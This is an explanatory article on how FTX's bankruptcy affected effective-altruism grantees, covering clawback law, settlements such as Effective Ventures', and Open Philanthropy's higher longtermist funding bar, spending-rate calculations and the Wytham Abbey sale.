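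A fraudulent transfer claim reaches back two years under section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, and state law often lets the estate go back further, commonly four years. The recipient need not have known of any fraud. The estate can win by showing either that the company moved the money to keep it from creditors, or that the company was insolvent and got less than reasonably equivalent value in return. A donation fits the second description well, since a donor usually gets nothing back that creditors could share. Kovite wrote that fraudulent transfer claims were harder to prove and less common than preference claims, and tended to target large or irregular payments.

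Some grants had come through the FTX Foundation, which did not appear to be among the bankrupt companies, but that gave grantees little protection. A reader explained in a comment on Kovite's *Process for returning FTX funds announced* (2022) that section 550 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the estate pursue both the first recipient of a payment and those who received the money from that recipient.

### The defences open to a grantee

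A recipient can defend against a preference claim by showing that it gave the company new value in exchange. Readers of Kovite's explainer disagreed about whether charitable work could count. One cited a 2004 appeals court decision, *In re JWJ Contracting*, in which the court explained that such an exchange is exempt because it does not shrink the estate. A grantee who writes a good paper on pandemic preparedness has fulfilled the grant's purpose, but the paper cannot be used to repay FTX's creditors. The best reply was that donations had improved FTX's reputation, and that courts tend to presume companies have sound reasons for their spending.

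If FTX was still solvent when it made an older donation, the estate can't use the easier kind of fraudulent transfer claim to recover it. Section 550 also protects people who received the money through someone else, if they gave value in good faith and didn't know that the estate could recover it. An employee who worked for a salary fits this defence much better than a charity that received a grant from another recipient.

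In 1998 Congress protected many donations to charities and religious bodies from fraudulent transfer claims, generally up to 15% of the donor's income for the year. But the protection covers only gifts by individuals, so it does not help a charity that received money from a company. A charity also cannot defend itself by showing that it has already spent the money on good work.

Charities could still negotiate. A reader of Kovite's December post wrote that after Bernard Madoff's investment fraud collapsed, the trustee dropped, or chose not to bring, 533 recovery actions because of hardship. He also settled a major claim against the charity Hadassah for about 58% of the disputed sum, to keep a non-profit hospital open. FTX's lawyers did not have to be as lenient, but they had similar reasons to avoid long lawsuits against recipients with little money.

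### Should Open Philanthropy have insured grantees?

People who wanted to set aside or return FTX money could apply to Open Philanthropy's emergency programme for replacement funding. One reader suggested that Open Philanthropy instead guarantee some or all grantees against clawback. A staff member replied that "for various reasons" Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer anything like this, but later added that the details were still open and that anyone worried about clawback should apply.

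A guarantee looked cheap because it would cost nothing unless the estate made a successful claim. For example, if a grantee had $100,000 of FTX money left and there was a 30% chance that the estate would pursue it and settle for half, the expected cost of a guarantee would be $15,000, compared with $100,000 for a replacement grant. A guarantee would also let the grantee keep working without worrying about each salary payment.

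But insurance changes how the other side behaves. One commenter imagined having a leg broken by a careless philosophy student. There is little point in suing an uninsured student, who cannot pay and could go bankrupt. If the student has insurance, a lawsuit makes sense, and the injured person has no reason to accept less because the money may be hard to collect. FTX's lawyers could likewise have pressed a small charity harder if they knew that Open Philanthropy would pay.

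If the guarantee in the example doubled the chance of a claim to 60% and led the estate to insist on full repayment, its expected cost would rise to $60,000, still less than the cost of replacing the grant. But these probabilities are invented, and nobody had good estimates in November 2022. All the claims would have come from the same estate, so if its lawyers were aggressive, Open Philanthropy would have had to pay on many guarantees at once. Open Philanthropy had just paused most new longtermist grants because it did not know how far its money would go. Refusing an open-ended guarantee was reasonable, although one with a fixed limit might have been affordable.

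### Legal and moral duties to return money

The same commenter distinguished legal clawback risk from "moral clawback risk". A grantee might have a complete defence in court and still feel obliged to give back money that had belonged to FTX's customers. A funder that replaces a grant in full is assuming that the grantee is certain to have to return the money, for one reason or the other.

Insurance against the risk of being morally obliged to return a grant is harder to design. Some people already believed they had to return everything, or nothing, so they had no uncertainty to insure. Others thought it depended on facts that had yet to come out, such as where the money had come from. Somebody would then have to decide whether a duty existed, and a grantee might be too quick to decide that it did if the insurer was paying. The commenter suggested that the insurer might match whatever the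 grantee was willing to return from its own funds. This would show that the grantee took the duty seriously, but it would do little for a person who had already spent the grant and had no savings.

Returning the money also carried a legal risk. In December 2022, FTX's new management announced a process for voluntary repayment. Kovite warned that grantees who repaid without getting a proper release of claims might face another demand for the same money, and strongly recommended that they see a bankruptcy lawyer before starting. Open Philanthropy's legal team was putting together a list of lawyers for them.

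Recipients had little financial reason to repay quickly. FTX said it would sue those who did not repay, but would charge interest only from the date of the lawsuit. Tax was a possible exception. A reader thought, but was not confident, that Americans who had to treat a grant as self-employment income for 2022 might not fully recover the tax on it if they repaid in a later year.

### Universities and GiveWell

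In early February 2023, FTX asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. The request did not mention the Future Fund or its grantees directly. In April, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reported that some university researchers were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. At least 20 researchers at top universities had been awarded more than $100,000 each, and university projects had been awarded over $13 million in total, according to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). These figures come from announcements, so they include money that never arrived.

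The University of Toronto was returning its grant of nearly US$500,000 in full, according to The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*. Two other Ontario universities, Western and Ottawa, left open what they would do about the grants their researchers had been promised. A large university can absorb such a loss far more easily than an independent researcher.

GiveWell negotiated with the FTX estate over $1.5 million that it had received through another charity, the New Ventures Fund, and had directed to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Ventures Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, so the recipient charities did not have to repay anything.

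### The Effective Ventures settlements

Effective Ventures, which housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and other projects, consisted of two linked charities, one British and one American. In December, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* (2023) that the charities had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

The American charity paid about $22.5 million of this. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that FTX had asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge in November to approve the settlement. The charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, which the estate agreed not to pursue, so the charity repaid roughly 89% of all it had received.

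A commenter in a forum thread started by Oliver Habryka thought the charity had probably concluded that it had no workable defence for the 2022 payments. Its defence for the 2018 payments was much stronger, because they were more than four years old when FTX failed and FTX's trading company may have been solvent when it made them. The commenter also thought it plausible that Effective Ventures could have saved money by fighting in court but did not want to be seen doing so. According to the court papers, many of the smaller recipients of FTX money passed on through the American charity would not be worth the cost of suing, and such recipients might have additional defences.

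The British charity had set aside all its FTX funding and used that money to pay its share, £3,340,021, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023). In return, the estate gave it a general release from all possible claims. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, had opened an inquiry in December 2022. It later recognised that the charity had taken expected and appropriate steps to protect its assets, according to Effective Ventures (2024).

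The Atlas Fellowship, a programme mainly for high school students, had received its FTX funding through the American charity but spent some of its budget through the British one. When the American charity froze the remaining money, the British charity had to cover a deficit of £1,403,659 from its unrestricted funds. It covered another £137,524 for Project Solve, which closed after losing FTX, its only funder.

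### Did Open Philanthropy pay?

Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the American settlement. Effective Ventures said only that all the funds used for the settlement had either come from FTX or been used "with the knowledge and support of their original donor", whom it did not name. It had also promised not to use new donations, or money already given to a specific project unless that money came from FTX.

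If a donor helped fund the British settlement, Open Philanthropy is the obvious candidate, because it provided about £39 million of the British charity's £62 million income in the year to June 2023. The accounts also show that the charity owed Open Philanthropy £3,352,129 in grants to be returned, which is within about £12,000 of the settlement amount. Open Philanthropy may have provided money in case the charity needed it for a settlement, and the charity may have been returning it. But the note recording the debt includes no reason for it, and the similar amounts could be a coincidence.

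Open Philanthropy therefore did not directly fund the British settlement, and it is unconfirmed whether it funded part of the American one. Either way, it probably bore some of the cost indirectly. If Effective Ventures used general funds to repay FTX or cover a deficit, it had less for its projects, and Open Philanthropy was the funder most likely to make up the difference.

### The estate's claims up to 2026

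The estate also pursued money that recipients had not offered to return. In October 2023 it asked a court to help it get information about $6.5 million given to the non-profit Center for AI Safety, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023). In January 2024 it agreed to a $16 million settlement of a lawsuit over philanthropic gifts to entities tied to Bankman-Fried, according to Wittenberg's *FTX Strikes $16M Deal To End Donations Clawback Suit* (2024).

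Most recoveries from charities did not need a lawsuit. Open Philanthropy's legal team drew attention to the figures in *FTX Examiner Report* (2024), a post about the findings of a court-appointed independent examiner. FTX companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. The estate's lawyers, working down from the largest, had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without litigation. They decided that the smallest donations would probably cost more to pursue than they brought in. But many people with grants under $50,000 had already received demand letters, and Open Philanthropy's legal team did not know where the cut-off was.

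These results suggest that insuring small grantees would have been cheap. The Future Fund's 119 awards below $50,000 totalled about $2 million by June 2022, so even a guarantee that paid out on all of them would have cost little by Open Philanthropy's standards. Insuring an organisation as large as Effective Ventures would have cost almost as much as replacing its 2022 funding.

On 13 May 2024 the estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. The claim was for fraudulent transfer under section 548, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024).

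The Bankruptcy Code generally gives an estate two years from the filing to bring clawback claims. After November 2024, a grantee was probably safe unless the estate had already sued or the grantee had agreed to extend the deadline. Existing lawsuits continued, but the estate abandoned some. In July 2025 it agreed to drop six suits seeking about $28.75 million from political organisations (Wittenberg, 2025, *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11*). In June 2026 the trust that recovers money for FTX's creditors dropped a $1.15 billion claim against the Bitcoin mining company Genesis Digital Assets and cannot bring it again (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *FTX Trust Drops $1.15 Billion Lawsuit Against Genesis Digital*).

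## How past grants were ranked to set a higher bar

Open Philanthropy set a new, higher funding bar through the same work that allowed it to end its pause. Karnofsky described the method in his post of 30 January 2023. Staff ranked the grants of the past 18 months, estimated how much Open Philanthropy could afford to spend each year, and set the bar at a point in the ranking that the budget could sustain. Karnofsky called this "a very messy, pragmatic exercise" and expected to improve on it later.

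### The ranking

The ranking covered nearly every longtermist grant Open Philanthropy had made since about July 2021. Each team lead ranked their team's grants, using both rough estimates of impact and intuition. Karnofsky then merged these rankings into a master list, mostly deferring to the team leads but also using his own judgement.

Staff added some grants made by FTX-associated funders to the ranking. Those projects were now competing for Open Philanthropy's money, so ranking only Open Philanthropy's own past grants would have understated the competition and probably set the bar too low.

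Rankers had one basic instruction, which was to rank one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. This favours large grants, sometimes over smaller ones that are better value for money. Suppose a $10 million grant would do 9 units of good per $1 million, and a $1 million grant would do 10. The large grant would do 90 units in total. A funder that chose the small grant would get 10 units and have $9 million left. If that money later did only 7 units per $1 million, it would add 63, for a total of 73, so the large grant would rank higher.

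A funder working down a list does not have to choose between a small grant and a large one, because it can pay for the small one and then the large one. After discussing the point with Bastian Stern, Karnofsky concluded that impact per dollar was the better rule. He suspected most rankers were using it anyway, because the instructions had been so vague.

Staff also divided some grants into portions and ranked each separately. The first $1 million for a project might rank far above the next $1 million, so an organisation could clear the new bar and still receive less than before.

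### How much to spend each year

Open Philanthropy also needed a budget to decide how far down the ranking to fund, so it estimated the annual spending that would use up its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years.

The formula for this is the one lenders use to work out a fixed repayment on a loan. Let a fund start with capital of 1, earn a return of r each year after inflation, and spend a fixed amount s at the end of each year. After one year it has (1 + r) − s. After n years it has

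(1 + r)^n − s × [(1 + r)^n − 1] / r

The fund runs out in year n if this equals zero, which gives

s = r / [1 − (1 + r)^−n]

With a 5% return over 20 years, (1.05)^−20 is about 0.377, so s is 0.05 divided by 0.623, or 8.0% of the starting capital. Over 50 years, s is 5.5%. Karnofsky gave the same two figures. The table adds shorter periods and the amount a fund would still have after ten years, adjusted for inflation.

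| Years until the money runs out | Annual spending, as a share of starting capital | Annual spending from $1 billion | Share of starting capital left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.1% | $231 million | none |
| 10 | 13.0% | $130 million | none |
| 20 | 8.0% | $80 million | 62% |
| 50 | 5.5% | $55 million | 94% |
| Never | 5.0% | $50 million | 100% |

Karnofsky thought the difference between 20 and 50 years was "not huge", though the 20-year rate is almost 50% higher than the 50-year rate. The budget depended even more on the share of Open Philanthropy's money that would go to longtermist work. For planning, Karnofsky assumed this share would end up between 30%, roughly the share so far, and 50%. Going from 30% to 50% increases the budget by two-thirds. Across both ranges, sustainable longtermist spending could have been anywhere from 1.6% to 4% of Open Philanthropy's total capital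 each year.

Karnofsky called the planning conservative because a longer review of the split between portfolios might give longtermist work more than half. The budget was only meant to give staff some reference points, so a wide range was acceptable.

### Where the line fell

Staff divided the ranked list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1. They worked out what Open Philanthropy would have spent if it had funded only tier 2 and better, then tier 3 and better, and so on. They considered a few possible cutoffs and broadly agreed on one, "with a heavy dose of intuition", as Karnofsky put it. Open Philanthropy would fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 grants under certain conditions.

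| Place in the ranking | Share of Open Philanthropy's past longtermist dollars | New guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 4 or better | about 40% | Fund |
| Tier 5 | about 30% | Fund under conditions |
| Below tier 5 | about 30% | Do not fund |

One condition for a tier 5 grant was that investigating it should not take a huge amount of staff time. Grantmakers also had to be wary of implying long-term support, because Open Philanthropy might stop funding this tier if the number of good opportunities kept growing.

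Between 40% and 70% of past spending would have passed, and Karnofsky offered 55% as a reasonable point estimate, which is roughly the share that would have passed if about half of the tier 5 money had met the conditions. The figures cover only Open Philanthropy's own grants. He gave none for the FTX-funded grants on the list, so outsiders could not check Ozden's suspicion that the Future Fund had used a lower bar.

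Karnofsky did not think the other 45% of past grants had been bad. Like project D in the invented example of a funder with $7 million, they would have gone unfunded because the bar was now higher. He expected Open Philanthropy's total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, since so many good projects now had no other funder.

The line also left the budget room to grow. Karnofsky estimated that spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace, which is about 8% of capital. Open Philanthropy was therefore planning to start at about 4%, less than the 5% return in his example.

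Suppose a fund has $100 million, spends $4 million in its first year and increases its spending by 20% a year. By the fifth year it spends $8.3 million, which is 8.4% of its assets. It still has nearly $99 million because investment returns have covered almost all of its spending. If it keeps spending $8.3 million a year, the money will last about another 18 years.

This fits Karnofsky's assumption that opportunities would grow faster than capital for the next few years and at about the same rate for a while after that. In the long run, he wanted to be on track to spend the money within about 20 years, and he hoped other funders would have arrived by then if the work still made sense.

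To apply the guidance, a grantmaker had to judge whether a new proposal was at least as good value as the weakest grants in tier 4, which required knowing some of those grants well. Experienced staff could do this, but applicants could not, and a new grantmaker would have needed time to learn.

### A reader's reconstruction

Haydn Belfield, a reader, tried to convert the percentages into dollar amounts. He searched Open Philanthropy's public grants database for longtermist grants made since the start of July 2021 and found 142, worth about $235 million. This was his own reconstruction, not the list Open Philanthropy had ranked.

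Applying Karnofsky's percentages to Belfield's total gives about $94 million of past grants that clearly passed the higher bar, and at most $165 million that passed it at all. The point estimate is $129 million, leaving $106 million of grants that Open Philanthropy would no longer make. To maintain its spending, it would have needed to find about that much better work to fund over the next 18 months. Finding that much was plausible, since the Future Fund alone had given out more than $190 million.

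These are shares of money, which can differ greatly from shares of grants. The smallest grant on Belfield's list was for $2,400, while the ten largest came to about $129 million. Those ten happen to make up 55% of the total, the same as Karnofsky's point estimate, so the result would have matched his estimate if they had passed and the other 132 grants had failed.

The largest grant was $38.9 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. It made up about a sixth of the total. Moving all of it from tier 4 to tier 5 would have taken about 17 percentage points off the share that clearly passed.

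Another reader, Rubi Hudson, asked whether the bar had risen equally for individuals and organisations, but got no answer. This cannot be worked out from the percentages, because individuals mostly receive small grants. Open Philanthropy could have rejected nearly all of those grants, or none, without much effect on the dollar total.

Belfield also asked whether it was a wild misrepresentation to say the new bar required a project to beat the average longtermist grant of the past 18 months. That reading is roughly right if "average" means the middle of the ranking, measured in dollars. But if a few grants do far more good than the rest, the mean value per dollar will be well above the middle, and a project could clear the bar while falling well short of the mean.

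His figures allow a rough guess at Open Philanthropy's longtermist capital, which it did not publish. Spending $235 million over 18 months is about $157 million a year. If that was about 4% of the capital, the total was about $3.9 billion. If Open Philanthropy had spent only on the 55% that passed, and added nothing new, the estimate would be about $2.2 billion. The higher figure is more likely because Karnofsky expected spending to stay level or rise, but the database was incomplete and the 4% is an inference.

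### Why Open Philanthropy did not estimate value per dollar

Karnofsky acknowledged that it would be better in theory to set the bar by estimating the value per dollar of every present and future grant. Berger and Favaloro described this method for a funder with perfect information. A longtermist funder might measure value by how much a grant reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

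Open Philanthropy had already done something like this in global health. According to Berger, it roughly doubled its bar there, so that each dollar had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year. That works out at about $50 for an extra year of healthy life. A researcher with an idea for a malaria drug can compare its expected cost per healthy year with this figure before applying.

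When the careers adviser Benjamin Todd asked whether the marginal longtermist grant now did two or three times as much good as before, Karnofsky replied that he had no good answer. Open Philanthropy had only ranked the grants, largely because their value was hard to quantify. Karnofsky had tried making formal estimates and seen others try, but none of the results had persuaded him to change what he would have done anyway. He thought a useful version would take far more work, and he preferred to have staff find and assess grants.

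Cotra had earlier estimated that Open Philanthropy's last dollars could save the world at an expected cost of about $200 trillion if spent on research to speed up the response to new pathogens. She considered this figure cautious and thought that work on AI could do better. A forum reader pointed out that it implied a cost of $20 billion to reduce existential risk by 0.01%, which the reader could not reconcile with Open Philanthropy's actual grants or with their own estimates. A bar based on Cotra's figure would have let through almost any grant with a credible effect on existential risk.

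The example of five projects shows the limits of a ranking. A funder with $7 million can choose the right three projects from their order alone, without knowing that C does exactly 7 units of good per $1 million. But to decide whether to spend another $3 million on D this year or save it, the funder has to know how D's 5 units per $1 million compare with what the money would do later. It can't learn that from the order of this year's projects, or learn whether the $3 million would do more good in global health.

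A budget-based bar therefore assumes an answer to the most important question, how much to spend. If the next 18 months produced many more excellent proposals than the last 18, Open Philanthropy would have to notice and adjust the bar. The ranked grants also came from a period when money was plentiful and some projects had raised it easily. Karnofsky accepted these risks for the time being because guidance was urgent and Open Philanthropy could always change its spending rate.

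### Did the plan fit short AI timelines?

The day after Karnofsky's post, a reader named Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked why Karnofsky had chosen 20 and 50 years. Many people in the field, including Cotra at Open Philanthropy, had recently come to expect AI powerful enough to transform the world much sooner than that. Cirstea suggested also planning for the possibility that the AI money would have to be spent in five to ten years. Under the formula, that would mean spending 13% to 23% of capital a year.

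Other readers at first voted heavily against Cirstea's comment. Robi Rahman asked them to explain why. He argued that a funder expecting such AI within 20 years had little reason to set up a 50-year stream of research grants, and should either spend the money now or invest it in something that would still be useful after the AI arrived. Dickens objected only to the public forecast Cirstea had cited, which he thought used too weak a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can.

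Karnofsky replied on 21 March 2023 that even if powerful AI would probably arrive well within 20 years, spending everything by then would not obviously be right. A funder might want money for a "crunch time" shortly before powerful AI arrived, when it would be much clearer what would help. There might also be a 10% to 25% chance that it would take longer, which was some reason to keep money back. He agreed that faster spending would make sense if the grants just below the bar were good enough, but he had "eyeballed" the ranking and did not think they were.

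The last point is the most persuasive, since a short deadline does not make a weak project strong. But ranking past grants by merit cannot show whether a grant just below the line would do more good than one made in 2035. That comparison requires the kind of estimate Open Philanthropy had just decided it could not make reliably. The ranking therefore gave little support to Karnofsky's judgement, though he may have been right.

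Three months before the post, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) had modeled the same problem. In the model, a single funder divides its spending between safety research and influence over AI developers, with diminishing returns to both, and invests the rest of its money. The chance that AGI turns out well depends on how much research and influence the funder has built up by the time AGI arrives. The goal is to find the spending schedule that maximizes that chance.

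With a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and a problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule spent about 12% of capital a year in the 2020s. The best rate was 25% to 35%, depending on the difficulty, if the 50% date was 2030, and roughly 5% to 15% if it was 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending on AI risk was at most 3% a year and concluded that this was too low.

They also measured how much a funder would lose by spending 4% a year indefinitely, which is about the rate at which Karnofsky's plan began. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule did 39% better than this if the 50% date was 2030, 15% better if it was 2040 and 12% better if it was 2050. Open Philanthropy planned to increase its spending over time, so its loss on the same assumptions would have been smaller.

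Cook agreed with Karnofsky in the comments that money for a crunch time was valuable. In the model, a funder that got six months' warning and spent 10% of its money in that time did 36% better than one with no warning. But the warning also made it best to spend faster beforehand, which Cook and Corlouer thought might surprise people. So in this model, the prospect of a crunch time was a reason to keep some money in reserve, but it did not justify spending slowly now.

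In a different model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with an aggressive forecast of when AGI would arrive. The post says that the model is wrong but might be right in the ways that matter. Open Philanthropy's 20-year pace of 8% lies between that 5% maximum and Cook and Corlouer's middle case. The large difference between these two careful models makes it easier to see why Karnofsky did not want to base the bar on one.

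The objection has grown stronger since. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably surpass the best human experts at everything they can do remotely by computer in the early 2030s, within about ten years of the ranking. By then, a fund that had spent at the 20-year pace would have roughly two-thirds of its starting capital left, and one on the 50-year pace would have nearly all of it. Some of that money could pay for work in a crunch time, but research and training take years and can't all be bought in a few months.

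Open Philanthropy spent faster as time went on. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the previous year. In 2026 Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz were approaching a spend-down rate. Both statements cover global health as well as catastrophic risks, and more than $200 million of the 2025 total came from other donors, so they do not show how quickly the longtermist capital was shrinking, if it was shrinking at all.

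### The private tiers

Open Philanthropy did not publish the ranked list. In a popular comment under Karnofsky's post, a reader, weeatquince, asked it to do so, pointing out that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy's own global health staff were very specific about which projects were above and below their bars. The commenter argued that publishing the list would help people founding new organisations know what to propose, let other donors fund good work that Open Philanthropy had passed over, and allow outsiders to point out errors.

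Weeatquince had seen public evaluations make a difference. After Weeatquince used another longtermist fund's published grant evaluations to criticise it for neglecting policy work, some other funders began to look into policy work. Weeatquince also saw would-be founders in biosecurity hesitate because they could not tell whether Open Philanthropy based its decisions mainly on the people running a project or on its expected results.

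Aleks_K, another reader, thought publishing the rankings would do harm by creating first-tier and second-tier organisations. People would attach a tier to an organisation when staff had judged only one of its grants, and they would rarely know the private information behind the ranking. Jason, a third reader, added that staff had compiled the list quickly and had probably taken the most care with grants near the expected bar. He would have treated any tier as accurate only to within one tier either way.

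Jonas Vollmer volunteered to have the Atlas Fellowship's tier made public, and the leaders of Rethink Priorities and Lightcone did the same for their organisations. Linch, another reader, joked that he would volunteer any organisation he might found in future, provided its tier was "pretty good". A voluntary list did have this weakness, since it would mostly attract organisations that expected to do well. After five days, Vollmer withdrew his support for publication because he had come to think that the forum would misread the results and discuss them poorly. He still wanted to know the Atlas Fellowship's tier.

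Belfield estimated that Open Philanthropy would have to ask 100 to 120 grantees for permission, and that many would want to see or dispute their tier first. This would have taken up the time of senior staff, who were already short of time.

A simpler proposal was to tell each grantee its own tier in private. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities understood that Open Philanthropy was not doing this. It would have avoided a public ranking, and an organisation that learned it had fallen below tier 5 could have started looking for other donors before its grant ran out. Some grantees would have disputed the result, but they were going to learn it eventually.

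Karnofsky answered other questions in the thread but not these. In the post, he had said he could give little public detail because the bar was defined by comparison with specific grants. He encouraged people to apply if in doubt, since strong applicants sometimes underestimated their chances. This advice helped people decide whether to apply, but did little to help them decide whether to leave a job and start an organisation.

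### Wytham Abbey

Open Philanthropy has publicly identified one large grant that fell below the new bar. It was for Wytham Abbey, a historic manor house near Oxford that Effective Ventures bought in April 2022 as a venue for workshops, retreats and conferences. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants, totalling £17.3 million (about $23.2 million), to buy, renovate and run the house. It modelled the project on venues that the Rockefeller and Brocher foundations had supported.

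Neither grant appeared among the ten largest on Belfield's list, although at least one was easily big enough. Open Philanthropy was behind on publishing its grants. Adding both would have brought his total to about $258 million, and Wytham Abbey alone would have been about a fifth of the money below the bar under the 55% estimate.

The staff member who investigated the grant later explained why Open Philanthropy made it. Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021, when longtermist funders seemed to have more money than good projects, and it was experimenting with approving proposals by default if they were ready to start. In its survey of about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work, many said that in-person events had strongly influenced them. Hiring a venue near one of the movement's main centres often cost $30,000 to $100,000 per event, and suitable places filled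 up early.

Open Philanthropy put the real cost in the low millions of dollars because Effective Ventures could resell the house. Staff worried that renovation would cost more than expected, that too few events would suit the house, and that the purchase was moving too fast. They agreed in advance that Effective Ventures would sell if the venue did not prove cost-effective.

The investigator also sat on the board of Effective Ventures. One reader was astounded that the same person could be on both sides of so large a transaction, when a colleague could have assessed the grant. Another considered the conflict of interest mild, because the investigator gained nothing personally. The leaders of both organisations knew about both roles.

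Max Daniel evaluated the project for Open Philanthropy after the bar had risen. He compared the venue's running costs with what Open Philanthropy would pay for the benefits of the events held there. The costs were clearly too high at the new bar, even before he counted the money tied up in the building. The venue would have comfortably met the bar Open Philanthropy used before November 2022. This is one of the few public indications of how far the bar moved, and it suggests a large change.

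Daniel thought the venue's prospects were a closer call, because costs might fall and the events might improve. He also considered whether bad publicity would put off organisations that might have used the house, but gave this less weight than the venue's track record and practical matters such as the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. He recommended that Open Philanthropy stop funding the project and that Effective Ventures sell the house.

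In March 2024 Berger wrote that he did not regard a grant falling below the new bar as a big problem in itself. He argued that if a funder's expected funding drops by half and none of its grants look less attractive, it was not spending aggressively enough before. This is reasonable as a general rule, since a funder that made only the grants it would still make with much less money would have left useful work undone.

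Berger thought he had been wrong not to object to the grant when he was co-chief executive. He had not considered it a major risk to Open Philanthropy, so he had felt it was not his place to stop it. He had missed how easily people could mock the house as an "effective altruist castle". The house became a symbol of hypocrisy and self-serving behaviour, and damaged the reputations of people who had nothing to do with it. Berger still wanted Open Philanthropy to make bold bets, but became warier of grants that could look extravagant and harm a wider community.

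Rob Gledhill of Effective Ventures announced on 11 November 2025 that the sale was complete. The house sold for £5.95 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). Effective Ventures had lowered the asking price on the advice of property experts and chose not to wait for the country estate market to recover. It planned to use the proceeds for its own operations and other charities.

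The sale recovered only about a third of the £17.3 million. The grants had also paid for renovation and running costs, so the remaining £11.4 million or so was not all a loss on the building, but it was far more than the low millions of dollars that Open Philanthropy had expected the project to cost. Berger wrote his defence of the grant 20 months before the sale, and Daniel's finding that the venue would have passed the old bar applied only to its running costs. If Open Philanthropy had known in 2021 what the venue would sell for, the purchase might not have cleared even the lower bar it used then.

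## Which Future Fund commitments were replaced

The Future Fund had supported more kinds of work than Open Philanthropy's emergency programme, which covered only AI risk, biosecurity and community growth. In June 2022, the Future Fund gave a breakdown by subject of the $132 million it had awarded so far.

| Subject | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million |
| Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million |
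| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million |
| Other | 17 | $16 million |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10 million |
| Epistemic institutions (forecasting and other aids to accurate beliefs) | 21 | $8 million |
| Economic growth | 9 | $7 million |
| Values and reflective processes | 13 | $3 million |
| Great power relations | 6 | $2 million |
| Research to help the fund improve | 4 | $1 million |
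| Space governance | 7 | under $1 million |

The first three subjects, which roughly match the fields Open Philanthropy invited, received about $84 million. The other eight received about $48 million, or 36% of the total, across 95 awards. Taken at face value, these figures mean that more than a third of the Future Fund's money had gone to work that Open Philanthropy was not offering to support.

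That share is probably too high. Only one staff-led award came under "Other", and it was for $15 million, so it was almost certainly the grant to Longview Philanthropy. Longview planned to use the money for research on global priorities, nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist issues, and Open Philanthropy might have funded some of that work itself. Counting the whole grant as inside the three fields lowers the share outside them to a quarter.

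The labels can also make the Future Fund's spending look closer to Open Philanthropy's priorities than it was. A third of the Future Fund's money for biological risk was a single $10 million investment in HelixNano, a start-up developing a vaccine against all variants of Covid. At Open Philanthropy, a Covid vaccine would have had to compete for funding with preparations for much worse pandemics.

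The fund had already paid many awards in full or in part, so these needed little or no replacement. Service (2022), in *Crypto company's collapse strands scientists*, found it unclear how much of the $132 million had been paid out. 1Day Sooner, a pandemic preparedness group known for supporting vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, had received $375,000 from the Future Fund and the FTX Foundation. Effective Ventures had also received large sums before the collapse. Grantees like these needed replacement funding mainly if they had to return what they had received.

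Some commitments may also have ended before FTX collapsed. On 31 August 2022, the fund's website listed a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. A reader pointed out in a comment on the fund's launch post that the grant later disappeared from the site.

### Six grantees

For a few grantees, it is possible to compare what the Future Fund promised with what Open Philanthropy did.

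| Grantee | Future Fund promise | Paid by the Future Fund | Open Philanthropy's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Goldstein, University of Maryland | not stated | not stated | $350,000 over three years |
| SecureBio | $1.2 million | unclear | a grant in November 2022, later $570,000 and $4 million |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | about $14 million | unclear | $11.4 million to its parent charity in December 2022 |
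| Swift Centre | $2 million | unclear | $200,000 |
| HelixNano | $10 million | unclear | no known grant |
| Korbinian Kettnaker, University of Cambridge | $158,000 | nothing by November 2022 | no known grant |

A grantee listed with "no known grant" may not have applied, may have found another donor, or may already have had the money, so the label does not mean that Open Philanthropy refused a grant.

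The grant to Goldstein, who studies how neural networks generalize to data outside their training set, is the clearest case of replacement. Open Philanthropy linked the grant directly to its call for grantees affected by the Future Fund's collapse. Open Philanthropy did not mention how much the Future Fund had promised, so Goldstein may have received more or less than he lost. But the grant provided three years of support, much more than a bridge or exit grant would.

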